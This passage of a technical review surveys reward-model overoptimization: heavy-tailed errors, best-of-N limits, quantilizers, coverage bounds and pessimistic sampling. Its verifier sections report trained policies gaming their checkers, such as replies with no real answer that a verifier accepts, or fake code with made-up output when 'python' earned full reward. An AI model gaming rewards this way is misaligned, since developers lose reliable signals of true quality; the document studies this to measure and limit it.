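El-Mhamdi and Hoang give a rough rule for heavy-tailed errors. If the correlation between measure and goal is ρ over all candidates, selecting a smaller fraction than √(1/ρ² − 1) can be counterproductive. At ρ = 0.99 this fraction is 14%, comparable to best-of-7. Selecting the top 1% safely would require a correlation of 0.99995. The rule is far too cautious for Gaussian errors, and it may be too cautious for some heavy-tailed ones. When they gave the goal a power-law tail as well, true reward kept rising until they were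 selecting about one candidate in four million.

A heavy tail may not show up at realistic values of N. Gui and colleagues simulated errors from Student's t distribution, whose tail gets lighter as a parameter called the degrees of freedom increases. With between 2.5 and 6 degrees of freedom, true reward had clearly begun to fall by N = 512. With 30, it was still rising, although by the theorem it must eventually return to the average. This is a serious problem for anyone who wants to certify a reward model by sampling. They show that adding a very small heavy-tailed component to the error can leave the observed curve essentially unchanged and still guarantee an eventual decline.

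Nor does a KL penalty remove the problem, as Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, argue for heavy-tailed errors.

### When errors depend on quality

Kwa and Thomas describe the complete loss of the gain as "catastrophic", which seems too strong. If the optimized policy is no better than the base policy, the developer has wasted some effort. Under their assumptions the optimized policy can't be worse than the base policy, because independent error never makes selection worse than random choice. Losing the gain would still be a serious failure for a developer who was relying on optimization to make an unsafe base model safe.

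A better reply is that real errors may not be independent of the true reward. In the worked example, the reward model overrates only worthless answers. Suppose instead that it adds the same large bonus to one in 1,000 answers at random. Best-of-1,000 then has an average true reward of 74 instead of 37. Best-of-10,000 averages 90 instead of almost 0, because about ten answers usually get the bonus and the reward model picks the best of them.

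Kwa and Thomas expect dependence in practice. For example, an AI's more ambitious plans can do more good or more harm, and they are also harder to evaluate. Dependence can also help, since a formal proof may be both excellent and easy to check.

El-Mhamdi and Hoang show how much harm can result when the error depends on the goal. In their construction, the error has zero mean and the same variance at every level of the goal, so both measures look harmless. But the error's tail is heavier when the goal is worse. Very strong selection then favours the levels with the heaviest tails, and the expected value of the goal falls without limit.

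Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, find that dependence between the goal and the error does less damage when the two are jointly Gaussian. As long as the goal varies more than the error, selection still raises the goal without limit. They also construct a heavy-tailed case in which large errors tend to accompany small values of the goal, and selection drives the goal to its minimum. This happens faster when the error has a lighter tail, so a lighter-tailed error isn't always safer if it depends on the goal.

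Gaussian errors can also do harm if they vary more for some answers than for others. Gui and colleagues prove that if true reward is bounded and the noise is largest at one level of quality, best-of-N converges to that level as N grows. So if bad answers have the noisiest scores, best-of-N eventually returns bad answers. In one of their simulations where this made true reward decline, the reward model still ranked about 83% of pairs correctly.

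Improving a reward model can therefore make it a worse target for optimization. Suppose true reward has a standard deviation of 1 and every score has independent Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 2. Best-of-1,000 selection then raises true reward by about 1.4. Now remove the noise from every answer whose true reward is more than one standard deviation above or below the average. The reward model becomes more accurate, but the gain drops to about 0.4, because noise can no longer raise the scores of excellent answers but can still raise those of hundreds of middling ones.

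Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada (2026), in *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems*, apply similar reasoning to problems with right and wrong answers. They treat best-of-N as a contest between the highest-scoring correct answer and the highest-scoring incorrect one. Suppose that both groups have Gaussian scores, that correct answers score higher on average, and that incorrect answers have more variable scores. Going from one draw to two improves the results, because that depends only on whether a correct answer usually beats an incorrect one. But with enough draws, the incorrect answers win almost every time. The highest incorrect score catches up with the highest correct score at roughly

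N = exp( (difference in means)² / (2 × (difference in standard deviations)²) )

For instance, let correct answers' scores have a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 1, and let incorrect answers' scores have a mean of 0. The crossover comes at about N = 7 if the incorrect answers' standard deviation is 1.5, and at about N = 3,000 if it is 1.25. Given one correct and one incorrect answer, the reward model scores the correct one higher 71% of the time in the first case and 73% in the second, a difference that a test of a few hundred pairs would probably miss.

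## Does held-out accuracy predict what happens in training?

In theory, two reward models with almost the same accuracy can lead to very different policies. To find out how often this happens in practice, researchers measure the accuracy of several reward models, optimize a policy against each one, and check whether the more accurate models led to better policies. In other experiments, they add known errors to an exact reward and record which ones make the policy worse.

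### Comparisons across reward models

Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*, built ten reward models from the same language model and the same comparisons, but flipped a different share of the labels for each. Each of the ten then took a turn as the true reward, with the other nine as imperfect versions of it, which made 90 pairings. They optimized a policy against every reward model and calculated how much of the possible improvement each imperfect one had delivered:

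share of possible gain = (gain from optimizing the imperfect reward model) / (gain from optimizing the true reward)

Both gains are in true reward, compared with the base policy.

Accuracy predicted this share fairly well. Under best-of-N, the rank correlation between the two was 0.75, where 1 means the orderings match and 0 means they are unrelated. Under proximal policy optimization (PPO), a common reinforcement learning algorithm, it was 0.61. Their Kendall's correlations imply that when two of these reward models were compared, the more accurate one led to the better policy about 83% of the time under best-of-N and 73% under PPO.

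Reward models with similar accuracy could still behave very differently. Wen and colleagues calculated how accuracy would determine the real share of the gain in score if all errors were independent Gaussian noise, and found pairings of true and imperfect reward models that didn't fit. True reward hardly fell as best-of-N selection got stronger when one reward model served as the true reward, but it fell noticeably for nearly all the imperfect models when another did, even though some of the accuracies were similar.

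They also looked for a more predictive test. Drawing the test answers from the language model they were going to optimize made no consistent difference. The quality of the paired answers mattered more. The most predictive pairs compared a middling answer with a poor one for best-of-N, and a good answer with a middling one for PPO, probably because PPO pushed the policy further, so mistakes near the top of the ranking mattered more. Scoring five answers per prompt instead of two helped slightly, raising the correlation for PPO from 0.64 to 0.67.

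Randomly flipping labels makes a reward model worse in a controlled way, but real reward models also differ in their training data, base models and biases. Frick and colleagues ran a more realistic comparison of nine popular reward models. For each one, they started with the same language model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, and had the reward model score 16 answers to each of 8,000 prompts. The top-scoring answer became the preferred one, and an answer from a random place in the ranking became the rejected one. They then trained the language model on these pairs with direct preference optimization (DPO), which makes preferred answers more probable relative to rejected ones and doesn't score any new answers during training. Members of the public compared the trained models' answers without knowing which model was which, casting 12,190 votes.

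The benchmark scores had a correlation of 0.77 with the final human ranking, and the best single predictor was accuracy on pairs that people had judged. A reward model's ability to rank 20 language models against each other had almost no relation to the result. Scores on the older RewardBench correlated negatively with the result among these nine reward models.

Nine reward models are too few to estimate a correlation precisely. By the usual approximation, an observed value of 0.77 is compatible with a true value anywhere between about 0.2 and 0.95. Frick and colleagues also compared a dozen measures across a dozen domains, so the best predictors probably look better than they are because of the optimizer's curse.

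On pairs with one correct and one incorrect answer, the 20-billion-parameter version of the InternLM2 reward model was right 63% of the time and the 7-billion-parameter version 60%. But the policy trained with the smaller version scored 31 points higher in public voting, which corresponds to winning about 54% of direct votes between the two. Four of the nine reward models produced policies that scored slightly below the original language model, though the differences were within the margin of error.

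A reward model's weakest area may also predict the outcome of training better than its average does. Frick and colleagues scored each reward model on six categories of prompt, including coding, mathematics and hard prompts. The correlation between accuracy and the human ranking peaked at 0.80 when they summarized each model by its lower category scores. They suggest that training can exploit a weakness in any one area. This is plausible, but the improvement is tiny for a sample of nine models. It appeared in nearly every measure they tried, but this is weaker confirmation than it sounds because all the measures describe the same nine models. Training with DPO is also a mild test of exploitation, because the preferred answers came from best-of-16, which moves only about 1.8 nats from the base policy.

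Malik and colleagues tested a much larger sample of 113 reward models, using each to pick the best of 16 answers on seven sets of tasks, including mathematics, coding and factual questions. The correlation between a model's RewardBench 2 score and its average result on these tasks was 0.87. Accuracy on factual questions was the most predictive part of the benchmark.

The same benchmark was much less useful for predicting the results of reinforcement learning. An open language model called Tulu 3 was trained with PPO against 17 reward models. The starting model averaged 54.1 across nine tasks, and a version trained with DPO on similar data averaged 60.3. Very low benchmark scores were some indication of poor results. But among reward models that shared the policy's background, all those scoring from 49.8 to 68.5 on the benchmark produced policies that performed about as well as the DPO version.

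Other reward models did much worse in training than their scores suggested. Some were built on Llama 3.1 Instruct, which shares a base model with Tulu 3 but had different later training. These included some of the top scorers on the benchmark, and they often failed to improve the policy at all. Results also dropped when the reward model's training prompts differed from those used in PPO. Malik and colleagues therefore advise developers to apply a successful reward model's recipe to their own language model instead of downloading the top scorer. Because they reported the best checkpoint for each reward model, a policy that improved and then got worse would still have looked good.

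More recently, *Personalized RewardBench* (Ma, Gao and colleagues, 2026) tested whether reward models can predict what a particular user wants. Each of its 2,830 pairs has two good answers, only one of which covers the points the user cares about. Human raters gave both answers high marks for factual accuracy, but on the user's criteria the preferred answers averaged nearly 5 out of 5 and the others about 1.5. The best model tested, Gemini 3 Flash, reached at most 76% accuracy in any subject area.

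Ma and colleagues then optimized a small language model against six reward models. The rank correlation between accuracy and results was 0.26 under best-of-16 and 0.37 under PPO. Six reward models are too few to support their claim that the benchmark is a faithful predictor, which they base mainly on two older personalized benchmarks doing even worse. A random ordering of six models would reach at least 0.26 about one time in three, and at least 0.37 about one time in four. Each accuracy is precise to within about 3 points, but that doesn't make up for having so few models.

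The size of these correlations depends heavily on which reward models are compared. If the models range from almost useless to excellent, ranking them by accuracy will usually get the broad order right. But a developer choosing among the leaders of a benchmark is comparing models that are all strong, and small differences in their accuracy can easily matter less than where each model makes its mistakes.

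### Accurate reward models can make training slow

Wen and colleagues and Malik and colleagues both found that accuracy predicted the results of best-of-N better than those of reinforcement learning. This may be partly because best-of-N uses only the order of the scores, while reinforcement learning also depends on the gaps between them. This explanation doesn't depend on the policy exploiting errors. During reinforcement learning, an answer becomes more probable to the extent that it scores above the policy's average. If all the answers the policy is likely to give have nearly the same score, training barely changes their probabilities.

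Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, measure this with the reward variance:

reward variance = average of (score − average score)², over the policy's own answers to a prompt

Suppose scores range from −1 to 1. A reward model scores gibberish at −1 and everything the policy writes between 0.50 and 0.51, in the right order. Its accuracy is perfect, but its reward variance is at most 0.000025.

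They prove that the time needed to raise the average reward by a fixed amount is at least

constant × (reward variance)^(−1/3)

where the variance is an average over the training prompts at the start of training. Cutting the variance by a factor of 1,000 therefore makes this minimum ten times longer. The bound applies to the true reward as well as to the reward model's score.

A second theorem covers a simplified policy with a separate adjustable number for every answer. For any such starting policy, there is a perfectly accurate reward model that makes training arbitrarily slow, and another that ranks almost every pair wrongly but makes training fast. The inaccurate one works because it scores a single good answer far above everything else. This is an extreme case, and Razin and colleagues stress that it doesn't mean accurate reward models are generally bad for training.

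To test the theory, the researchers trained a language model with 2.8 billion parameters against five ordinary reward models, using a stronger reward model as the true reward. They made a sixth by shrinking the gaps between the true reward's scores without changing their order, so it ranked every pair of answers correctly. With all scores on a common scale, the sixth model had a reward variance of 0.11, compared with 0.31 to 0.63 for the other five. True reward rose much more slowly under the sixth model than under less accurate ones, even though the other five ranked only 59% to 66% of the policy's own answer pairs correctly.

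After one pass through the training prompts, the gain in true reward had a correlation of 0.83 with reward variance and −0.28 with accuracy on the policy's own answers. The negative correlation is largely due to the artificial sixth model, so it shouldn't be taken as typical. A simple average of variance and accuracy had a correlation of 0.94. In the first couple of passes, training on one of the ordinary reward models raised true reward faster than training on the true reward itself. This advantage was temporary, because with an imperfect reward model the true reward levels off sooner and may start to fall.

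Reward variance also depends on the policy. A reward model may separate one language model's answers clearly and give almost equal scores to another's. When Razin and colleagues trained several language models with four public reward models, the reward model that led to the highest true reward differed between language models. This could help explain why some top scorers on RewardBench 2 failed to improve Tulu 3. Alternatively, those reward models may have made more serious mistakes on Tulu 3's answers. Benchmark scores can't distinguish these two explanations.

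Training curves can show whether reward variance is too low or the policy is exploiting an error in the reward model. In the first case, the score and the true reward both rise slowly, and further training helps. In the second, only the score keeps rising, and further training makes matters worse. Low variance wastes computing time, but it doesn't fill the policy's output with overrated answers. It also doesn't affect best-of-N, for which a perfectly accurate reward model is always optimal.

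### A better verifier that failed in training

Exploited errors are easiest to study on problems with checkable answers, because researchers can compare the reward with the truth. In training on such problems, the reward usually comes from a verifier, which marks each answer right or wrong. A verifier makes a false positive when it accepts a wrong answer and a false negative when it rejects a right one.

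Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *From Accuracy to Robustness*, studied verifiers for mathematics. When programs that compare answers by fixed rules accepted an answer, it was correct more than 99% of the time. But they rejected about 14% of correct answers, often because of an unexpected format. To recover some of these, the researchers had a small language model recheck every answer the rules rejected. This raised the trained policy's average score on mathematics benchmarks from 55.0 to 57.3.

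They then fine-tuned the small language model to make it a better verifier. On a fixed set of answers that the rules had rejected, it improved in both respects:

| | Before fine-tuning | After fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Share of right answers that it accepted | 49% | 62% |
| Share of accepted answers that were right | 68% | 73% |

In training, however, the improved verifier gave a worse result. The policy's best average was 55.6, barely above the result with the rules alone. After about 450 rounds of training, the verifier's reward rose sharply, while the true reward, as judged by GPT-4o, eventually fell steeply. The policy had learned to produce replies that the verifier accepted even though they contained no real answer. The fixed test was unlikely to reveal this because it consisted of genuine attempts at the problems.

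Another fine-tuned verifier, xVerify, was more accurate than either version of the small model, yet its reward stayed within 0.004 of the true reward throughout training, so we should not conclude that greater accuracy caused the failure. xVerify accepted 78% of the right answers, and 90% of the answers it accepted were right. It gives its verdict directly, while the verifier that failed writes out its reasoning first. Huang and colleagues suggest that the written reasoning gives a policy more opportunities to steer the verdict, and they recommend verifiers that give only a verdict. The advice is sensible, but they tested only one such verifier in training.

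The small model before fine-tuning also accepted many empty or meaningless replies when the researchers supplied them deliberately, but the policy never learned to exploit this in training. Huang and colleagues suspect that their policy was too weak to find the exploit. If so, a verifier that worked well with one policy could fail with a stronger one, even though its accuracy on the fixed test would be the same.

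### Random errors and systematic errors

In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) ran a more controlled test by adding errors to an exact checker for decimal arithmetic problems, such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756. They trained two open language models, Qwen3-1.7B and OLMo3-7B, which started at about 20% correct and reached about 90% with the exact checker, without the added errors.

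A random error, in their definition, doesn't depend on the problem or the answer once we know whether the answer is right. A systematic error does depend on them, so a policy may learn to trigger it or avoid it. The outcomes were:

| Error added to the exact checker | Result |
|---|---|
| Flips moderate shares of verdicts at random | Delay |
| Rejects right answers in a common format | Delay |
| Rejects all answers in English | Longer delay |
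| Accepts wrong answers that are close to the right one | Plateau |
| Accepts any answer containing the word "Certainly" | Plateau |
| Accepts any answer containing the word "python" | Collapse |

A delay means the policy learned more slowly but ended up at about the same level. In a plateau, it improved but stopped short of that level. In a collapse, it ended up worse than it had been earlier in training, and with "python" it got almost nothing right.

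Systematic false negatives did surprisingly little lasting harm, because the policy could learn to avoid them. When the checker rejected everything in English, Qwen learned to answer in Chinese, and OLMo found a way to make the language detector fail. Both then learned arithmetic. False negatives that the policy can't avoid are worse. If a verifier rejects every answer to some type of problem, training on those problems can't teach the policy anything.

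Systematic false positives were more harmful. When the checker accepted near misses, nearly all of the policy's wrong answers were near misses by about step 50. Almost every answer then earned the full reward, so the reward no longer pushed the policy to become more exact. When the checker rewarded "Certainly", the policy opened with that word and mostly continued to reason correctly. Rewarding "python" led it to write what looked like computer code and then make up the output.

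The error rate at the start of training didn't predict these outcomes. Egashira and colleagues also tested checkers that accepted near misses only above the right answer, or only below it. These one-sided checkers accept half the range of wrong answers that the two-sided version does, so they make strictly fewer mistakes. Yet the results were worse, especially for OLMo. This is probably because one-sided errors push the policy to consistently overestimate or underestimate, while two-sided errors leave the right answer in the middle of the accepted range.

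### Why random errors do less harm

According to Egashira and colleagues, Ang Lv and others argued in 2025 that this kind of training tolerates up to 40% randomly flipped labels with little loss. Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye examined the question in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* (2026), using short programming problems and rewarding each program by the share of unit tests it passed. The language model wrote a group of programs for each problem, and with probability p the researchers reversed every test result in the group.

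Reversing a whole group turns each push on the policy into an equal push in the opposite direction. On average, then, leaving aside some details of the algorithm,

push with noise = (1 − 2p) × push without noise

At p = 20%, the average push is 60% as strong as normal. At 40% it is 20% as strong, and at 50% it disappears. Below 50%, the average push still points in the right direction, so the policy learns more slowly but doesn't learn the wrong thing.

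The results broadly fit. Without noise, the language model passed 89.0% of tests late in training. It scored less than one point lower with noise of up to 20%, and 2 points lower with 30%. At 40% and above, its score dropped substantially. The 95% interval at 20% noise runs from 2.9 points lower to 1.8 points higher, so the data don't rule out a somewhat larger loss. There were also only 90 test problems.

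The same amount of noise can have different effects depending on how it is applied. When Plesner and colleagues flipped 10% of test results individually, the final score was 85.2%, compared with 88.3% when they flipped whole groups and 88.4% without noise. Individual flips can change which program in a group looks best, whereas a group flip either preserves or reverses the whole comparison. Most of these settings had only a few runs, so the exact differences are uncertain.

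Other studies found more damage, according to a summary by Egashira and colleagues. Cai and others saw a stronger effect from random errors, though a correction to the training algorithm recovered the loss. Zhu and Kang replaced the reference answers. Performance collapsed completely with random answers, and the gains were smaller with wrong answers from another language model. These results conflict less than they seem to, because a checker with a wrong reference answer gives the wrong verdict on that problem every time, so the errors don't average out over repeated attempts. In the experiments of Plesner and colleagues, each encounter with a problem had a fresh chance of a correct reward.

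They also tried language models as judges, whose errors do depend on the program. Training with a 30-billion-parameter judge gave a peak score of 87.1%, compared with 90.0% for exact tests. With a 4-billion-parameter judge, the policy peaked at 70.4%, then fell to 65.2% while the reward from the judge kept rising. That is the usual sign of overoptimization, although each judge had only one training run and the researchers didn't establish what, if anything, the policy was exploiting.

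### Which errors a policy learns to trigger

"Certainly" and "python" are both single words that earned a full reward, but one led to a plateau and the other to a collapse. Egashira and colleagues explain the difference by asking whether the answers that contain a trigger are better or worse than the policy's other answers. They start from the advantage, which compares an answer with others to the same problem:

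advantage = (reward − group average) / group standard deviation

The conditional advantage of a trigger is the average advantage of the answers that contain it, calculated with the true reward. Suppose a policy gives four answers to a problem and only one is right. The right answer has an advantage of 1.73, and each wrong answer has an advantage of −0.58. If a phrase appears in the right answer and one wrong answer, its conditional advantage is 0.58. If it appears only in two of the wrong answers, its conditional advantage is −0.58.

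To test the idea, they repeated the experiment with many three-token phrases as triggers. The outcome depended mainly on the conditional advantage and on how often the phrase appeared before training:

| | Positive conditional advantage | Negative conditional advantage |
|---|---|---|
| Common at the start | Plateau | Collapse |
| Rare at the start | Can become common, then plateau | Fades, with little effect |

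A rare phrase that earns full reward even in wrong answers becomes more common during training if it tends to appear in right answers, because those answers become more common too. Eventually the policy can get full reward whether or not its arithmetic is correct. The phrase becomes rarer if it tends to appear in wrong answers, because training also rewards right answers, which seldom contain it.

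The starting frequency of wrongly accepted answers matters because a verifier gives the same reward to every answer it accepts, right or wrong. Under the exp(score/β) weighting, all accepted answers therefore grow by the same factor, and their proportions relative to each other stay the same. Suppose a policy starts with 20% right answers and 0.1% wrong answers that the verifier accepts. Even under very strong optimization, only about 0.5% of its answers end up wrong. If it starts with 10% wrongly accepted answers instead, a third end up wrong.

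Actual training can do worse than this, as the collapse with "python" shows. The trigger is probably much easier to learn than the right answers, because it works on every problem while the right answer is different for each one.

These experiments don't cover very rare errors. Egashira and colleagues chose phrases that appeared in 5% to 15% of the untrained model's answers, so even a "rare" trigger was far more common than one in 1,000. They also tested one systematic false positive that was practically impossible to exploit, and it only delayed training. So a systematic error can do little lasting harm if the policy can't learn what triggers it.

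Using the exact checker for some steps also helped. One step in ten was enough to remove most of the damage in the plateau cases. In the collapse case, one step in ten only slowed the decline, but one step in two prevented it. The policy usually kept using the trigger but learned to combine it with correct answers.

### From verifiers to reward models

Some of this should apply to reward models trained on human preferences. Their errors also depend on features that a policy can learn to produce, so the share of overrated answers can rise during training, as the share of wrongly accepted answers did.

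The reassuring results about random noise carry over less well to a trained reward model, which gives the same answer the same score every time. Any mistake it learned from the human labels is therefore permanent, even if the mistakes in the labels were random. If the reward model's mistakes follow no pattern, reinforcement learning may still have trouble exploiting them, but best-of-N can exploit them with enough samples.

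Reward models also differ from verifiers in giving scores on a continuous scale. A verifier never gives a wrong answer a higher reward than a right answer it accepts, but a reward model may score an overrated answer above every good one. The ratio of good to overrated answers then changes during training. A verifier's reward also stops rising once it accepts every answer. The reward from a model that favours length or flattery may have no such limit, so answer quality could decline where it would level off with a verifier.

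For the same reason, conditional advantage at the start of training may be misleading for a reward model. Longer answers might be better at first because they are more complete, but worse later because they are mostly padding. A developer could look for this by having people rate a sample of the policy's answers at several points in training and comparing the long answers with the short ones. But that only works for features the developer already suspects, and people's ratings of helpfulness are much noisier than a check on arithmetic.

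Developers can also limit the damage with measures such as a KL penalty or a short training run, which these experiments mostly leave out. Whether these measures are enough depends on how quickly the policy finds the errors.

Accuracy is therefore useful for choosing a reward model, since more accurate ones give better policies on average. It is much less useful for ruling out a bad failure, which depends on what the reward model overrates and whether the policy can learn to produce it. A trial run with the real policy tests both, if people or an exact checker judge samples of the policy's answers along the way. But the trial can miss failures that appear only with further optimization. The fine-tuned mathematics verifier, for example, tracked the true reward closely for about 450 rounds before it failed.

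## How much optimization does a measured average error allow?

A mathematical bound can cover many policies at once, whereas a trial run covers only one policy trained for one length of time. If a developer knows how often the reward model misjudges the base policy's answers, and limits how far optimization can move away from the base policy, the developer can calculate in advance the maximum error on selected outputs.

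### Capping how much likelier an answer can become

Suppose that optimization makes no answer more than B times as likely as it was under the base policy. Write p₀(y) for the probability of answer y under the base policy, p(y) for its probability under the optimized policy, and e(y) for the size of the reward model's error on it. Then

error on selected outputs = Σ p(y) e(y) ≤ Σ B p₀(y) e(y) = B × average-case error

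This requires only that the errors are nonnegative. It also holds when averaged over prompts, as long as they come from the same source as the test prompts.

For best-of-N, B = N, because it can return an answer only if at least one of its N draws produced it, and the chance of that is at most N times the chance on a single draw.

A quantilizer has a cap by design. It ranks answers by score and samples from the top fraction q in proportion to their base probabilities, so each of those answers becomes 1/q times as likely and B = 1/q. Jessica Taylor proposed the idea at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies AI risk. The announcement, MIRI's *New paper* (2015), gives the example of an agent that maximizes its stock market winnings even if that causes a crash. For a given cap, no policy gets a higher average score than the quantilizer, because it gives the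 top-scoring answers all the probability the cap allows. At B = 100, its answers average the 99.5th percentile of the scores, compared with the 99th for best-of-100.

The one-in-1,000 example shows how tight the bound is. If the error is 1 for a worthless answer and 0 for any other, the average-case error is 0.001.

| | B = 100 | B = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Upper bound on worthless answers | 10% | 100% |
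| Best-of-N, with N = B | 9.5% | 63% |
| Quantilizer, with q = 1/B | 10% | 100% |

The quantilizer reaches the bound exactly, because all the worthless answers are in its top fraction, and best-of-100 nearly reaches it. So nobody can improve the bound without knowing more about where the errors are.

A developer could turn this into a certificate. Suppose reviewers read 3,000 random answers from the base policy and find no worthless ones. By the rule of three, they can be 95% confident that fewer than 0.1% of the policy's answers are worthless. Best-of-10 can return a worthless answer only if at least one of its ten samples is worthless, which happens less than 1% of the time. This argument doesn't depend on the reward model, so the certificate holds for every reward model, including one built to pick out the worst answers. However, it allows very little optimization, and the same audit gives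 no useful guarantee for best-of-1,000.

### Errors that cancel out

The bound must use the average absolute error rather than the signed average. If the reward model overrates half of the answers by 5 points and underrates the other half by 5, its average signed error is zero, yet a quantilizer could choose only overrated answers.

Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, works out when this matters. He splits true performance into the score and a hidden part that the score leaves out, and assumes that the hidden part costs the base policy at most k on average. If the hidden part can only lower performance, a quantilizer's true performance is at least

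average score − k/q

and no policy with the same cap has a better guarantee. If the hidden part can also raise performance without limit, then large hidden gains may be masking large hidden losses in the base policy's average. In that case, only copying the base policy comes with any guarantee.

Carey also tried quantilizers on three simple games in which the score was a flawed stand-in for the true objective. In one, a simulated hopping robot earned its score by leaning forward, although the aim was to travel. Quantilizers beat full optimization in all three games, but only one quantilizer, with q = 0.01 in the hopping game, did substantially better than plain imitation of human demonstrations. In the other two games, quantilizers did somewhat worse than imitation. One of these was pinball, the only game for which the theory offered a guarantee. Carey's quantilizers were neural networks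 trained to copy the best demonstrations, so they only approximated the policy that the theory describes.

### Squared errors and coverage

A cap on the largest ratio is a strict requirement, and a policy trained by reinforcement learning may not satisfy any useful one. The alternative is to limit the average ratio. Define the coverage coefficient as

C = average of p(y)/p₀(y), over the optimized policy's own answers

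The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality says that the average of a product is at most the square root of the product of the average squares. The error on selected outputs is the base policy's average of e(y) × p(y)/p₀(y), and the base policy's average of the squared ratio is C. Therefore

error on selected outputs ≤ √(C × mean squared error)

For best-of-N, C is at most N²/(2N − 1), or roughly N/2. In the one-in-1,000 example, the mean squared error is also 0.001, so the new bound is 22% at N = 100, looser than the cap's 10%, and 71% at N = 1,000, tighter than the cap's 100%.

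The squared-error bound does much better on the opening five-answer example. Best-of-100 has an error of 5.1 on selected outputs, and this bound is 5.3. Multiplying the average-case error by 100 gives a bound of 27, which is useless because the worst-case error is only 8. Cauchy–Schwarz is tightest when the answers that optimization favours most also have the largest errors, as in this example.

A bound on error also limits regret, the true reward lost compared with a stated better policy. If the reward model scores the optimized policy at least as high as the better policy, the optimized policy's regret is at most the error on its own answers plus the error on the better policy's answers. The better policy's coverage therefore matters too, because testing on the base policy's answers provides little evidence about the reward model's error on answers that the base policy almost never gives.

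### Choosing N

In *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, Huang and colleagues use these tools to find the best guarantee that any method could have. They let the method draw as many answers as it likes from the base policy and see each answer's score. Even so, for any coverage coefficient C from 16 up to the largest possible, there are cases in which the method's regret is at least

¼ × √(C × mean squared error)

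Here C belongs to the better policy. More computation can't get around this limit, because it comes from what the reward model doesn't know.

For best-of-N, they prove that regret is at most a constant times

R × C × log(R/ε) / N + √(N × ε²)

where R is the range of the rewards and ε² is the mean squared error. The first term shrinks as N grows, because more draws make it likelier that a good answer is among them. The second term grows with N, and it is the squared-error bound again with N in place of the coverage coefficient.

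If we ignore constants and logarithms and set R = 1, C = 20 and ε² = 0.00005, both terms are 0.1 at N = 200. This ε² is the mean squared error of a reward model that is wrong by the full range on one answer in 20,000. A smaller N raises the first term and a larger N raises the second. With the same simplifications, the theoretical limit is about 0.03. The relative gap widens as the reward model improves. If the mean squared error falls by a factor of 100, the limit falls by a factor of 10, but the best-of-N bound falls by a factor of only 4.6.

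Huang and colleagues also show that a better proof couldn't remove this weakness of best-of-N. Whatever N the developer picks, there are cases where regret grows like √(N × ε²), and cases where it is at least of order ε^(2/3), compared with ε for the limit. Best-of-N can come close to the limit if the better policy has a cap of its own, so that it never makes any answer more than a certain number of times as likely, and N is set a little above that number. But such caps can be very large even when the average ratio is small.

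### Pessimism at inference time

The trouble with best-of-N is that N does two jobs. It sets how many answers the method can look at, and it also sets how hard the method trusts the top of the ranking. Huang and colleagues propose a method called inference-time pessimism, which separates the two by adding a caution parameter β:

1. Draw N answers from the base policy and score them.
2. Find the threshold λ at which the average of max(0, (score − λ)/β) over these answers is 1.
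3. Give every answer the weight max(0, (score − λ)/β). This is the factor by which its probability should change.
4. Draw fresh answers one at a time, and accept each with probability equal to its weight divided by the largest weight possible. Return the first accepted answer. If N draws go by without one, return the next draw regardless.

Suppose scores run from 0 to 1, β is 0.1, and the first four answers score 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8. The threshold is 0.5, and the weights are 0, 0, 1 and 3. An answer with the top score of 1 would have a weight of 5, so the method divides each weight by 5 to get the probability of accepting that answer. It accepts the answer scoring 0.6 with probability 20% and the one scoring 0.8 with probability 60%. No answer can become more than about 5 times as likely, however many answers the developer draws. If one in 1,000 answers were worthless but had the top score,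 they would make up about 0.5% of the output.

With the best β, √(ε²/C), the method's regret matches the theoretical limit up to a constant factor. In the example with C = 20, β would be 0.0016 and the method would need somewhat more than 600 draws. Extra draws can't push regret above the guaranteed level, although true reward may still fall if it started out better than the guarantee. However, the best β depends on the mean squared error and the coverage coefficient, and developers rarely know either.

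In tests on grade-school mathematics problems, the accuracy of best-of-N rose and then fell as N grew, while pessimism held steady. However, Sriraman and Block point out that a well-tuned best-of-N mostly did better in those experiments, either reaching higher accuracy or needing fewer draws. (Block worked on both papers.)

*From Curiosity to Caution* argues that the method is too conservative, because it holds back all unusual answers, including good ones. The paper proposes penalizing individual answers instead. A small network learns to predict the reward model's internal features on typical answers, and each answer's penalty is proportional to the network's prediction error. On grade-school mathematics, plain best-of-N peaked at 79.3% accuracy and fell to 71.5% by N = 512. With the penalty, it peaked at 82.6% and fell only to 81.1%.

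On a harder set of reasoning problems from outside the penalty's training data, accuracy at N = 512 was 1.7% with the reward model alone, 22.1% with the penalty alone, and 11.0% with both. So on those problems, picking the most typical answer worked better than using the reward model at all. The penalty is promising, but its theoretical guarantee covers only a simplified linear setting, and a bad answer can still look typical.

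### Counting wins instead of reward

Sriraman and Block question whether best-of-N is inferior. They measure both the reward model's error and the policy's regret using comparisons between answers, because reward models learn from comparisons and developers usually compare policies by win rate, the share of comparisons in which one policy's answer beats another's. By this standard, best-of-N with a well-chosen N matches the best possible guarantee up to a logarithmic factor.

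The two results are compatible. In the analysis by Huang and colleagues, best-of-N fails in cases where rare answers have very high true reward. A policy that misses these answers has a much lower average reward but wins almost as often.

The proof uses the same cap of N, and part of it turns held-out accuracy into a guarantee. If no two answers tie, the winner of best-of-N outscores a fresh draw from the base policy with probability N/(N + 1). The true win rate can be lower by at most N times the reward model's error rate on pairs, so

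true win rate against the base policy ≥ N/(N + 1) − N × (1 − accuracy)

With the 99.8% accurate reward model from the one-in-1,000 example, this bound guarantees a win rate of 89% for best-of-10 and 79% for best-of-100. (The actual figure for best-of-100 is about 90%.) But unless accuracy is above about 92%, the guaranteed win rate never exceeds 50%, which is the base policy's win rate against itself. Few reward models are that accurate, and noisy labels would make it hard to show that one was. Best-of-N often helps with much less accurate reward models because their mistakes don't all fall on the answers it favours, but the bound covers the worst case, in which they do.

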